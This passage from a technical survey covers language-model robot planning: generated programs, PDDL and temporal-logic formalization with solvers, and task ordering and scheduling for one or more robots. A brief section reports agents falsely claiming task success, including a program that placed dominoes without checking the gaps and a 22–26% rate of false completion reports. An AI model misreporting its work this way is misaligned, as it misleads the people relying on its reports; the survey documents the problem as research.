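In the hardest version, programs written by experts averaged 88.5%, better than any model's. But the experts could debug their programs, while the models had one attempt. The models did better with several attempts, especially when a second model described in words what had changed in the camera image. Adding the raw images instead of a description gave worse results than error messages alone. Fu and colleagues built an agent that combined such descriptions with a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs per turn. It matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks.

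*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled a robot through the same set of actions, either one per reply or combined in a program. Across 30 simulated tasks, programs raised the success rate of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 from 64% to 75% and cut the average cost per attempt from $1.40 to $0.77. Codex with GPT-6 Astra gained only three percentage points, mostly because it tended to put just one action in each program.

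A further test with Claude Code examined where the gain came from. With three of the action sets, single actions succeeded 58% of the time, a fixed sequence of actions with no checks succeeded 66% of the time, and a program that could look at the scene and choose what to do next succeeded 76% of the time. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from putting actions in a sequence, and the other half from conditions and checks.

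The advantage of writing programs disappeared on a real arm. On five tasks, Claude Code succeeded 42% of the time with single actions and 36% with programs, while Codex succeeded 60% and 56% of the time. These differences are small enough to be chance, but on the same five tasks in simulation, Claude Code had done 23 points better with programs. On the real arm, grasps slipped, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position could differ by 1.5 cm. One program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and then reported success.

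*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. One agent writes tools in advance, each of which carries out a complete movement, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. During the task, another agent looks at the scene after every tool call and chooses the next one. On five simulated tasks, the system succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 24% for a program written in advance with the same tools. Much of the gap comes from one block-swapping task, but without it the averages are still 48% and 28%. Each method had only 50 attempts across the five tasks.

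These results favour writing the whole program in advance when the program has exact information about the scene and the agent has been able to practise. When a robot relies on cameras and handles slippery objects, it seems safer for the model to check the scene again between movements, though this requires more model calls. At $0.77 per attempt, the $20 that Merler and colleagues allowed for one reusable program would pay for about 26 attempts, although the tasks were different.

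### What testing and a sandbox can catch

Some mistakes are easy to find before the robot moves, while others need a test that somebody has thought of:

| Mistake | Kitchen example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | The code calls `peel(potato)` | Comparing the code with the list of functions |
| Invented object | The code looks for a pantry, but there isn't one | A simulator with an accurate list of objects |
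| Unforeseen situation | A fork is left on the table | A test that includes a fork |
| Wrong goal | The robot washes only the first mug | A rule that every mug must be clean |
| Slow search | The code tries millions of sequences | A time limit |

A time limit stops a slow search but leaves the robot without a plan. Random tests help with unforeseen situations only if they vary the right things. If a simulator changes the number of mugs but never adds a fork, the kitchen program will pass every test.

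Testing also helps with repair. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, describes ASPIRE, a system that records each function call with images from before and after it. Its success rate on one set of tasks rose from 14% to 62% when it used those records and a library of earlier fixes.

A test also needs a reliable way to judge success. The same survey reports that the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models scored 0.77 at judging whether a manipulation had worked, where guessing scores 0.5. In the simulated tasks that Bai and colleagues used, 26% of Claude Code's reports of finishing a task were false, as were 22% of Codex's. Many of the failures were visible in images the agents had already received.

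The agent that writes the program should not be able to change the evidence of how well it works. In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), the agent can edit its code but can only read the test protocol and the records of earlier runs.

Sandboxing generated code protects the computer more than the robot's surroundings. Before running a program, Code as Policies rejects it if it imports other software or uses Python's commands for running text as code. This makes it harder for a faulty program to delete files, but it would not stop the robot from putting a remote control in the microwave, because pick and place are permitted functions. Preventing that requires limits inside those functions, such as a list of things that may go in the microwave.

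A correct program can also fail because a function it calls returns the wrong result. If `wash(mug)` returns success after the mug has slipped out of the gripper, the loop moves on to the next mug and the robot goes on to wipe the table. Testing in a simulator where washing always works would not reveal this problem.

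## Planning as stating a formal problem for a solver

A language model can also write a formal description of the task and let an existing solver find the steps, so it doesn't have to write its own search code. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out that this separates interpreting the request from solving the resulting problem.

### The kitchen in PDDL

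A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the actions and stays the same from one task to the next. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. PDDL puts each fact in brackets, so hot(salmon) becomes `(hot salmon)`. One action in the kitchen's domain file might look like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?x ?place)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (at ?x ?place) (accessible ?place))
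  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (hand-empty)) (not (at ?x ?place))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, so the same rule covers taking the salmon out of the fridge and out of the microwave. The main part of the problem file is shorter:

```
(:objects salmon mug plate fridge microwave table)
(:init (hand-empty) (at salmon fridge) (at mug table)
       (accessible table) (accessible plate))
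(:goal (and (hot salmon) (at salmon plate)
            (clean mug) (clean table)))
```

The solver treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. This list doesn't include `(accessible fridge)`, so the robot has to open the fridge before taking the salmon out. With suitable rules for the other skills, the shortest plan is the earlier twelve-step plan without close(fridge). Basic PDDL doesn't represent how long actions take, so an engineer would have to define start(microwave) as an action that ends only when the food is hot, or use a version of PDDL that does.

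Now suppose the language model forgets `(hot salmon)` when it writes the goal. The solver returns a much shorter plan:

```
open(fridge), pick(salmon), place(salmon, plate), wash(mug), wipe(table)
```

A plan checker would accept this plan because every precondition holds and the final state meets all three remaining conditions. However, the plan solves the wrong problem, so the robot serves cold fish. The solver cannot detect this error because it never receives the original request.

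### LLM+P: the model translates and the solver plans

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, built an early system of this kind. A person supplies the domain file and one worked example, which consists of a task in ordinary words and its problem file. The system then works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the example and a new task in words, and writes the new problem file.
2. Fast Downward, the solver, searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
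3. GPT-4 translates the plan back into ordinary language, or the robot's software carries it out.

Most classical solvers are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid for the input files, and complete, meaning that they will find a plan if one exists. Some can also guarantee an optimal plan, such as one with the fewest steps. Completeness and optimality hold only if the solver has enough time and memory.

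Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from planning competitions. These are the shares of tasks with a valid plan:

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers by climbing | 0% | 20% |
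| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

The average success rate rose from 17% to 69%. When the solver had to guarantee the best possible plan, LLM+P succeeded on 46% of the tasks, partly because the search ran out of time. The success rate for changing tyres, for example, fell from 90% to 10%.

When GPT-4 planned by itself, it mostly violated preconditions, such as by having a robot bartender reuse shot glasses without cleaning them. Newer models write valid plans far more often, so the middle column is a poor guide to current systems. LLM+P's failures are more relevant today, because most came from mistakes in the problem file. In the tile-painting tasks, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the solver could not find a plan.

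Without the worked example, LLM+P failed on every task. In one file written without it, GPT-4 made up the term `(empty)` and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

A solver can also use details that a language model overlooks. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot with one gripper to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can on a side table. The problem file included the distances between locations. In the solver's plan, the robot carried the bottle to the side table, put it down, threw away the can and then took the bottle to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot went to the pantry first and came back for the can, at a total cost of 31.

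### Goals, starting states and action rules

A language model can write the goal, the starting state or the action rules. The goal is usually the easiest of these to write and the action rules the hardest. The goal tends to be short, and most of it is in the user's request. The starting state is longer and mostly missing from the request, since a user who wants the mug washed won't usually mention that the fridge is shut.

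The starting state also has to be up to date whenever the system plans again. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) tested models on Coin Collector, a text game in which the player explores rooms. When DeepSeek-Flash failed using a strategy that avoided assumptions about unseen parts of the game, the problem file still gave the player's old location in 96–97% of cases.

Action rules are the hardest part because they have to be right for every task. In their survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) conclude that writing a domain is inherently harder than specifying a task. They count 30 papers on writing tasks, 15 on writing domains and 15 on writing both. When a model writes both files, a mistake in one can spread to the other. For example, a new object in the problem file may need a new category in the domain file. TGPO, which trains a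 model to write subgoals for a solver, avoids this difficulty by using prewritten actions, as LLM+P does.

The order can change when a request is vague. If someone asks the robot to "get the kitchen ready for lunch", a camera and an object detector may supply most of the starting state, but writing the goal requires judging what the person wants.

### Inferring the goal from a whole household

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied vague requests of this kind in *TaskGround*. In one example, rain is blowing into a grandmother's home office while she waits for a call from her grandson. She asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready in there. The robot should infer that it needs to close the window, clean the table and the cup, and put the cup on the table.

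TaskGround first gives the language model a list of the objects in the home, and the model picks out the ones that matter. A program collects the details of those objects and their surroundings, and the model then writes an ordered list of goals. Fixed rules add goals that the model may have left out, such as closing a dishwasher before starting it. Another program turns each goal into actions and adds routine steps, such as opening a freezer before reaching into it. This program follows fixed rules instead of searching for a plan as a solver would, but the language model's task is similar to writing a PDDL goal.

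Li and colleagues compared this with giving the model the entire scene and asking it to write the actions directly. They used 400 tasks in two simulated environments. In some tasks only the final state mattered, while others also required the robot to do things in a certain order:

| Model and method | VirtualHome, final state | VirtualHome, order too | BEHAVIOR, final state | BEHAVIOR, order too |
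|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, writing actions | 46% | 26% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-5, TaskGround | 74% | 46% | 65% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, writing actions | 0% | 10% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TaskGround | 48% | 29% | 43% | 40% |

With TaskGround, a model small enough to run locally did about as well as GPT-5 did when it wrote actions directly. TaskGround also needed up to 18 times less input text, because it didn't put the full description of the home in the prompt.

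The shorter input explains only part of the improvement. When Qwen3.5-9B received the shortened scene but still wrote actions directly, it met 44% of the hidden conditions in the VirtualHome tasks where only the final state mattered. With the full TaskGround, it met 79%. The fixed rules helped too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of writing goals.

Models can miss goals that a user leaves unstated. In one task, a user planned to make a sandwich and "sip some water" at the dining table, and asked the robot to get the area ready. GPT-4o, writing actions directly, had the robot wipe the surfaces but not wash the dirty cup. A solver would not have corrected this, because it could not have inferred that the goal included a clean cup.

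### Planning for two arms

A robot with two arms could hold the salmon in one hand and open the microwave with the other. To use both arms well, the planner has to decide which hand does what and which steps can happen at the same time.

*LLM+MAP* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treated a robot's two arms as two cooperating robots. The researchers wrote the domain file themselves, including skills that need both hands. An object detector and a simple rule determined whether each object was within reach of the left hand, the right hand or both. GPT-4o then wrote the starting state and the goal. The solver returned a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two steps only when one depends on the other, so the arms can do independent steps in parallel.

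In one task, the robot had to serve fruit in a bowl that it could lift only with both hands. It first had to push the bowl into the middle of the table, where both hands could reach it. These are the success rates in simulation:

| Planner | Serving water | Serving fruit | Stacking four blocks | Stacking five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing the plan | 2% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing the plan | 67% | 63% | 94% | 77% |
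| OpenAI o1, writing the plan | 84% | 82% | 95% | 88% |
| LLM+MAP with GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |

With the solver, a model that could hardly plan these tasks by itself became the best planner in the comparison, though the reasoning models it was compared with, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. LLM+MAP's remaining errors in block stacking came mainly from goals that listed the blocks in the wrong order. Chu and colleagues left out random execution failures such as dropped objects, so the results measure only planning.

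The solver's speed was a limitation. It took about 2 seconds to plan how to serve water but 45 seconds to plan a stack of five blocks, which brought LLM+MAP's total planning time to 63 seconds, close to o1's 66. When the solver took too long, the system switched to a one-robot solver and then worked out which steps could run in parallel. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reports frequent solver crashes on its very large problems, so its evaluation compared the problem files with correct ones instead of running them.

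### Temporal logic: conditions on the whole plan

A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it cannot include the earlier request to wash the mug before touching the raw fish. The twelve-step kitchen plan breaks this rule, but it ends in the same state as a plan that obeys it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the difference:

```
(not holding(salmon)) until clean(mug)
```

LTL also has operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". Signal temporal logic adds real time limits, such as serving the salmon within ten minutes.

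To plan with an LTL formula, software can first turn it into an automaton, a small state machine that records how much of the formula the robot has satisfied. For the mug rule, the automaton starts in a waiting state and moves to an accepting state when the mug is clean. The robot may not hold the salmon while the automaton is in the waiting state. A search program then tracks the robot's state and the automaton's state together and looks for a route that ends in an accepting state.

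Language models have seen much less temporal logic than ordinary code, and sometimes leave out a bracket or half of a condition. Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues (2025), in *LTLCodeGen*, had the model write Python code that builds the formula. In that style, the mug rule would be:

```
ltl_until(ltl_not(holding_salmon), clean_mug)
```

Each function always produces a well-formed piece of logic, so any code that runs produces a formula without syntax errors. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.

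The real system plans only where a robot should go. Rabiei and colleagues tested it on 45 requests in a mock home and compared it with NL2LTL, a method in which the model writes the formula itself:

| Type of request | LTLCodeGen, GPT-4o | NL2LTL, GPT-4o | LTLCodeGen, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Several objects, or one to avoid | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| A required order | 100% | 47% | 27% |
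| Ambiguous | 70% | 60% | 0% |

LTLCodeGen produced no syntax errors in any of these tests, but many of its formulas had the wrong meaning. With GPT-4o-mini, all ten of its formulas for ambiguous requests were wrong. One of these requests came from a person with no date on Valentine's Day who wanted to watch a romantic comedy.

LTLCodeGen also asks the model to explain the instruction in words before writing the code. When Rabiei and colleagues removed this explanation, GPT-4o's success rate on requests with a required order fell from 100% to 60%. Writing code prevented syntax errors, and the explanation seems to have helped the model interpret the instruction correctly.

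A formula can also be stricter than the user intended. On a set of game maps, the system reached the exact targets 79% of the time, compared with 8% when GPT-4o wrote the route itself. In some of the failures, the robot could reach its first target only by passing through a later one. The user probably wouldn't have minded this, but the formula didn't allow it, so the planner found no valid route.

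### AutoTAMP: checking the translation through the plan

*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) added a check that the plan matches the request. The system translates the request into a formula in signal temporal logic, and a rule-based program sends any syntax errors back to the language model. A solver then plans a route. The language model compares the places the robot would visit, with times, against the original request and the formula. If it judges that the plan doesn't do what the user asked, it revises the formula and the solver plans again.

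These are the results with GPT-4 for a single robot in three simulated settings. In the last one, the robot had to collect keys to open doors:

| Method | House, no strict time limit | House, strict time limit | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the steps and receives feedback | 92% | 49% | 0% |
| Translation without checks | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| Translation with syntax check | 60% | 59% | 70% |
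| Translation with both checks | 83% | 82% | 88% |

Direct planning did best when the robot could visit places without a strict deadline or physical obstacles, because translating the request into a formal problem only added another chance of error. When there was a strict deadline or locked doors, the benefit of the solver's search outweighed that risk.

The check on meaning raised success by 18 to 23 percentage points. AutoTAMP has the solver check whether the plan is correct and uses the language model only to compare the plan with the request. No conventional program can make that comparison, because the request exists only in ordinary language. This use of the model is consistent with the argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models should not check whether a plan is correct.

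A plan can reveal an error that is easy to miss in a formula. Someone reading the five-step kitchen plan would probably notice that the robot never uses the microwave. But the check is fallible, and 12% to 18% of the single-robot tasks failed even with both checks.

### When the guarantee holds

The argument for using a solver has two premises:

1. The plan solves the problem in the files.
2. The problem in the files matches the request and the real kitchen.

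The plan is correct if both are true. The solver guarantees the first but cannot check the second. The second includes the action rules, so it also requires the robot's skills to work as those rules describe. The critics in LLM-Modulo have the same weakness.

Some mistakes in the files are much easier to notice than others:

| Mistake | Kitchen example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing starting fact | The file doesn't say where the mug is | The solver finds no plan |
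| False starting fact | The file says the fridge is open | The robot fails when it reaches for the salmon |
| Missing precondition | The rule for wiping doesn't require a clear table | The robot may knock over the mug |
| Missing goal | The file leaves out `(hot salmon)` | The robot completes the wrong task |

Solvers are useful for finding the first kind of mistake. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent terms and incomplete starting facts among the errors solvers expose, and uses solver output to guide corrections. However, when a solver finds no plan, that doesn't show whether the file is wrong or the task is impossible.

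A file that can be solved but misstates the task needs other methods. *PDDLCoder* (2026) therefore uses different tools for syntax errors, unsolvable files and solvable files whose plans conflict with the task. Tantakoun and colleagues report that language models are good at correcting syntax but less reliable at correcting meaning.

### How often a valid file means something else

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They gave GPT-4o a domain file and a task described in words, and asked it to write the problem file. Of its files, 96.1% followed PDDL's grammar and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

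Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing each file's text with a reference would reject some correct files. Zuo and colleagues' program first adds any implied facts to both goals. For example, if a goal gives every block a place, the robot's hand must be empty, whether or not the file mentions it. The program then represents each file as a graph of objects and the facts about them, and checks whether the two graphs match.

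The 24.8% probably understates how often GPT-4o understood a task. The models often added object types, such as "block" or "room", to domains that didn't use them, which the test counted as wrong. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. The test also covered only three simple domains, and GPT-4o is an old model. The results mainly show that the share of files with a solution can be a very poor estimate of the share that are right.

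Newer models can translate simple problems almost perfectly, but they still have trouble with added constraints. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Blocksworld problems with disguised names. Adding constraints lowered the model's score from 100% to 31% when it wrote PDDL for a solver, and from 88% to 25% when it wrote plans directly. Using the solver gave better results both with and without the constraints, but the solver couldn't make up for constraints that the model had translated wrongly.

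The choice of formal language also matters. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), models wrote files in PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, for tasks that included cooking. The files scored 99% for including the right actions, but 24% for durations, 10% for dependencies between actions and 1% for complete goals. The models did far better with a scheduling format that states these relations explicitly. PDDL2.1 could express many of the same problems once the structure was clear, so the low scores came largely from translating the tasks into PDDL2.1.

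### What people can check, and what symbols leave out

A person can check a short goal by reading it. The kitchen goal has four conditions, and someone who asked for hot salmon would probably notice if `(hot salmon)` were missing. A missing fact is much harder to find in a starting state that describes a whole house, so that list is better checked by a program that compares it with what the cameras detect. An expert needs to check the action rules, but only when the robot's skills change.

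Tantakoun and colleagues consider it uncertain whether solvable files match what people want, and note that simple domains are easier to verify than complex ones. For a complicated task, it may help to show the user the resulting plan, much as AutoTAMP shows the plan to its language model. A plain-language summary is easier to read than the file or the plan, but if a language model writes it, the summary could describe the original request and hide the mistake in the file.

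Even when everyone agrees on a file, another program has to decide from camera images whether a statement in it, such as `(clean table)`, is true. Basic PDDL also assumes that every action has its listed effect, so it can't express a 5% chance of dropping a wet mug. Other formal languages can represent probabilities, time and quantities, but someone has to supply the numbers.

The solver also ignores any preference that isn't in the files. If the domain has no symbol for overcooked fish, the robot could leave the salmon in the microwave until it dries out and still satisfy `(hot salmon)`.

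## Planning as putting given tasks in order

Ordering methods start with a given list of tasks, and the planner decides what order to do them in. A language model can write the order itself, or it can identify which tasks must wait for others and leave the ordering to a conventional program.

Few studies examine how well language models order tasks they are given. Most of the planners described so far choose the steps and their order together, so their results don't measure ordering on its own. Wang and colleagues counted violations of order rules separately, but their planners also had to choose where to put each object.

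### Precedence constraints and makespan

A precedence constraint is a requirement that one task be finished before another starts. The kitchen has two:

```
load the microwave → serve the salmon
wash the mug       → wipe the table
```

The two constraints make only a partial order, since the robot may load the microwave before or after it washes the mug. Four tasks have 24 possible orders. Half of these put loading before serving, and half of those also put washing before wiping, which leaves six.

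All six are valid, but they don't take the same time. The makespan is the time from the start of the first task to the end of the last. Loading takes 2 minutes, serving 1, washing 3 and wiping 2, and the microwave runs by itself for 4 minutes after loading:

| Order | Robot stands idle | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| load, wash, wipe, serve | 0 minutes | 8 minutes |
| load, wash, serve, wipe | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
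| wash, load, wipe, serve | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| load, serve, wash, wipe | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| wash, load, serve, wipe | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| wash, wipe, load, serve | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

In the best order, the robot loads the microwave until minute 2, washes the mug until minute 5, wipes the table until minute 7 and serves the salmon by minute 8. Nothing beats this, because the robot has 8 minutes of work to do and one arm to do it with. The salmon sets a second limit, since loading, heating and serving it takes 7 minutes however many robots help:

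```
makespan ≥ the larger of  (the robot's own work, the longest chain of dependent tasks)
         = the larger of  (2 + 3 + 2 + 1,  2 + 4 + 1)  =  8 minutes
```

With a second robot to wash and wipe, the makespan would fall to 7 minutes and no further.

Extra conditions can change which order is best. In the 8-minute order, the hot salmon sits in the microwave for a minute. If the owner wants it served as soon as it is ready, the best order takes 9 minutes. If the robot has to wash the mug before touching the raw fish, three orders remain and the fastest takes 10 minutes.

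Finding a valid order is therefore a different problem from finding a fast one. For TaskGround, the system that infers goals from vague household requests, Li and colleagues told the language model to list prerequisites first and accepted any consistent order where the order didn't matter. That instruction is enough to get a valid plan, but it doesn't distinguish the 8-minute order from the 12-minute one.

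### Finding constraints and calculating times

Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*, tested whether models could calculate the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks. Their collection, AsyncHow, has about 1,600 everyday activities, many of them from the how-to website WikiHow. For each activity, they gave the model the steps, their durations and the precedence constraints. They assumed unlimited people and tools, so the right answer was always the total duration of the longest chain, which would be 7 minutes in the kitchen example.

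GPT-4 answered 13% of the questions correctly without examples. With three worked examples that showed the reasoning, it answered 66% correctly, and 78% when it also had to write the steps and constraints as a graph first. Its accuracy still fell sharply as the number of steps and constraints grew. A conventional program always does this calculation correctly, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

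GPT-4 was much better at identifying the constraints. To build the collection, Lin and colleagues had it mark which steps depended on which, and checked the method on tasks that people had already marked. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked dependencies that are correct with the share of true dependencies that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.90 on one set of tasks and 0.86 on another with less familiar topics, while crowdworkers scored 0.89 on both.

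Newer reasoning models are better at arithmetic, so the 13% figure is out of date. But the contrast suggests having the language model supply the constraints from its everyday knowledge and a program work out the schedule.

### Reordering commands by vote

Zhang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Vote-Tree-Planner*, kept the whole job inside the language model but gave ordering a stage of its own:

1. GPT-3.5 writes 30 plans for a task, using the code-like prompt from ProgPrompt.
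2. A program collects every distinct command in those plans, such as open(microwave).
3. GPT-3.5 receives this pool and the original instruction, and arranges the commands into 20 new plans.
4. The program merges the 20 plans into a tree. Plans that begin with the same commands share a branch, and each command gets one vote for every plan that passes through it.
5. At each fork, the robot carries out the command with the most votes.

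With error correction on, the robot tries the second-ranked option when a command fails. If every option at a fork fails, it returns to an earlier fork in the tree, but this doesn't undo anything it has already done in the room.

Only the third step puts given items in order. Even there, the pool can contain commands that the task doesn't need, so the model also has to choose which ones to use. It must be able to repeat commands too, because the robot has to open the microwave twice in the twelve-step kitchen plan.

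Zhang and colleagues used a set of 35 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and ran each test ten times. These are the results without error correction, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Planner | Success | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| Vote-Tree-Planner, random branches | 0.33 ± 0.08 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Vote-Tree-Planner, most votes | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |

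With error correction, Vote-Tree-Planner reached 0.48 and ProgPrompt 0.38, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. The difference is about three tasks in 35.

The middle row matters most for judging whether reordering helps. When the robot followed random branches of the tree, it did no better than ProgPrompt, so the gain seems to come from the voting, and the experiment doesn't show that reordering helps by itself. The random test may be a little harsh on reordering, however. If the program ignored votes when choosing among branches, a branch from one odd plan had the same chance as a branch that most of the plans shared. Voting on the original 30 plans would have been a better test of what reordering adds, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

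They also list a success rate of 0.28 for Tree-Planner, an earlier system that merges plans into a tree. They copied that number from the Tree-Planner paper because its code was unavailable, so this comparison is weaker than the one with ProgPrompt. All of these results come from GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

Voting at each fork has a weakness similar to that of greedy decoding. Suppose 12 of the 20 plans start by opening the fridge and then split into three groups of four identical plans, while the other eight are all identical and start with the mug. The robot opens the fridge and ends up following a plan that appeared four times, although another plan appeared eight times.

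### Dependency graphs and several robots

With more than one robot, the planner also has to decide who does what. Obata, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LiP-LLM*, left that decision to linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under fixed limits. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model picks the necessary skills one at a time from a fixed list, using the same kind of score as SayCan's usefulness score.
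2. The model writes down which skills depend on which, and a program turns this into a dependency graph. If the graph contains a loop, such as A before B before A, the model tries again.
3. The program finds the skills that no longer depend on anything unfinished and assigns them to robots.
4. After the robots carry out their skills, the program deletes those skills from the graph and returns to step 3.

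The assignment in step 3 is the solution to this problem:

```
maximise    the sum of  w(j, k) × x(j, k)  over all robots j and skills k
where       x(j, k) = 1 if robot j does skill k, and 0 otherwise
subject to  at most one skill per robot and one robot per skill
```

For robot arms, the weight w is 1 minus 0.3 times the distance to the object, with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a kitchen has two arms, and loading the salmon and washing the mug are both available at the start. Arm A is 0.2 from the salmon and 0.9 from the mug, and arm B is 0.6 from the salmon and 0.1 from the mug. If A loads and B washes, the weights add up to 0.94 + 0.97 = 1.91. If they swap tasks, the weights add up to 0.82 + 0.73 = 1.55. The first total is higher, so A loads the salmon and B washes the mug.

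Obata and colleagues compared LiP-LLM with two planners that leave everything to language models. In RoCo, the robots agree on a plan through dialogue. In SMART-LLM, one model divides up the work and assigns it in stages. These are the success rates for two simulated arms moving blocks and bowls on a table:

| Instructions | LiP-LLM | RoCo | SMART-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93% | 71% | 62% |
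| Renamed objects | 93% | 69% | 11% |
| Ambiguous | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| With an added bowl | 50% | 22% | 37% |

LiP-LLM did this with an older language model than the other two, which used GPT-4, so a better model doesn't explain its lead. The dependency graph may not explain all of it either, and Obata and colleagues did not test their system without the graph. The largest gap appeared when the instructions used different names for things, such as "cube" for "block". A planner that writes its own commands can copy the wrong name. Scoring a fixed list prevents this mistake, which has little to do with the order of tasks.

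With five robots in two rooms, LiP-LLM's success rate fell to 31% on the hardest tasks, still above SMART-LLM's 4% and RoCo's 0%. All the tests took place in simulation with known object positions.

LiP-LLM also does not account for how long skills take. In the kitchen, its plan would allow the salmon to be served as soon as the robot had loaded the microwave, unless someone had added the four minutes of heating as a separate task.

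*OSDAG* (2026) describes a similar system whose scheduler works while the robots act. One robot can fetch a bowl while another is still putting something down. On two tasks with many dependencies, removing unnecessary waits between independent subtasks cut the total completion time from 22.7 to 15.2 seconds and from 41.6 to 26.0 seconds.

### GRANT: filling the waiting time

A single robot can also save time if it knows which jobs will run without it. *Cook and Clean Together* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model for this, called GRANT, and a dataset of 60,825 problems set in 3D scans of real rooms. Each problem lists four to seven jobs and how long each should take. GPT-4o wrote the jobs and durations, and Liang and colleagues corrected them.

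GRANT labels each job as one that needs the robot throughout, like wiping a table, or one that the robot only has to start and check later, like heating food. It then calls a solver, which treats the wait as a knapsack problem and fills as much of that time as possible with jobs that need the robot. GRANT uses the resulting schedule to write the steps and mark each object's location in the scan.

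In the kitchen example, the knapsack holds 4 minutes, and the items are washing (3 minutes) and wiping (2 minutes). Only one fits, so the solver would pick washing, the longer task. The robot would then stand idle for a minute, serve the salmon and wipe the table, for a makespan of 9 minutes. In the 8-minute order, wiping runs past the end of the heating, which a strict knapsack doesn't allow. The same thing seems to happen in an example from Liang and colleagues, where the robot saves 29 minutes of a 30-minute wait. The solver also receives no precedence constraints, so it can't account for the robot having to wash the mug before wiping the table.

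To measure speed, Liang and colleagues calculate what share of the possible saving a schedule achieves:

```
time efficiency = (time with no overlap − time of this schedule)
                  / (time with no overlap − best possible time)
```

Without any overlap, the kitchen takes 12 minutes, so the 9-minute order has an efficiency of (12 − 9) / (12 − 8) = 75% and the 10-minute order 50%. These are the averages on the test problems:

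| Model | Time efficiency |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 25% |
| Grounded 3D LLM, trained on the same data without the solver | 42% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 73% |
| GRANT | 73% |
| GRANT, with the correct scheduling information | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, matched GRANT without using a solver, though it couldn't locate the objects in the scan. GRANT's solver took less than 4 milliseconds, even with 50 jobs. GRANT's weak point was labelling, as it recognised only 55% of the jobs that could run unattended, and the solver can't use the waiting time in jobs that aren't labelled that way. Liang and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a physical robot.

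### TaPeR: constraints from demonstrations

A robot can also learn precedence constraints by watching people, without a language model. Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026), in *TaPeR*, did this with two to seven recorded demonstrations per task. Their program first estimates how consistently one step comes before another. If n demonstrations contain both steps and the first comes earlier in k of them, the estimate is:

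```
T = 1 − I(1 + k, 1 + n − k)
```

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at one half. T is the probability that people do the two steps in this order more often than not, assuming every possible share was equally likely before any demonstrations. After two demonstrations that agree, T is 87.5%, and after seven it is 99.6%.

But a consistent order may just be a habit. Somebody who always washes the mug before heating the salmon would produce a high T for a constraint that doesn't exist. TaPeR therefore multiplies T by 0.05 unless the objects suggest a reason for the order. For example, a person must pick up tongs before moving sausages with them, and where the cutlery goes depends on where the plate is. Later stages remove weak and redundant links from the graph.

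On eight tasks with an average of 9.6 steps, TaPeR's graphs reached an F1 score of 0.95. Röfer and colleagues then chose demonstrations in which people mostly used similar orders. TaPeR still scored 0.92, while an older method, which assumes a constraint until it sees a counterexample, scored 0.82. The older method did better when there were more than three demonstrations and they were varied.

The approach might miss the kitchen's second constraint, that the mug must be off the table before the robot wipes the table, because the mug and the cloth never touch and knowing the position of one does little to predict the position of the other. A language model could probably supply that constraint from general knowledge.

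Röfer and colleagues also had a robot arm carry out three of the learned tasks, using different valid orders where the graph allowed them. They give no success rate and note that the arm was sensitive to where the objects were placed.

### Tests with delays

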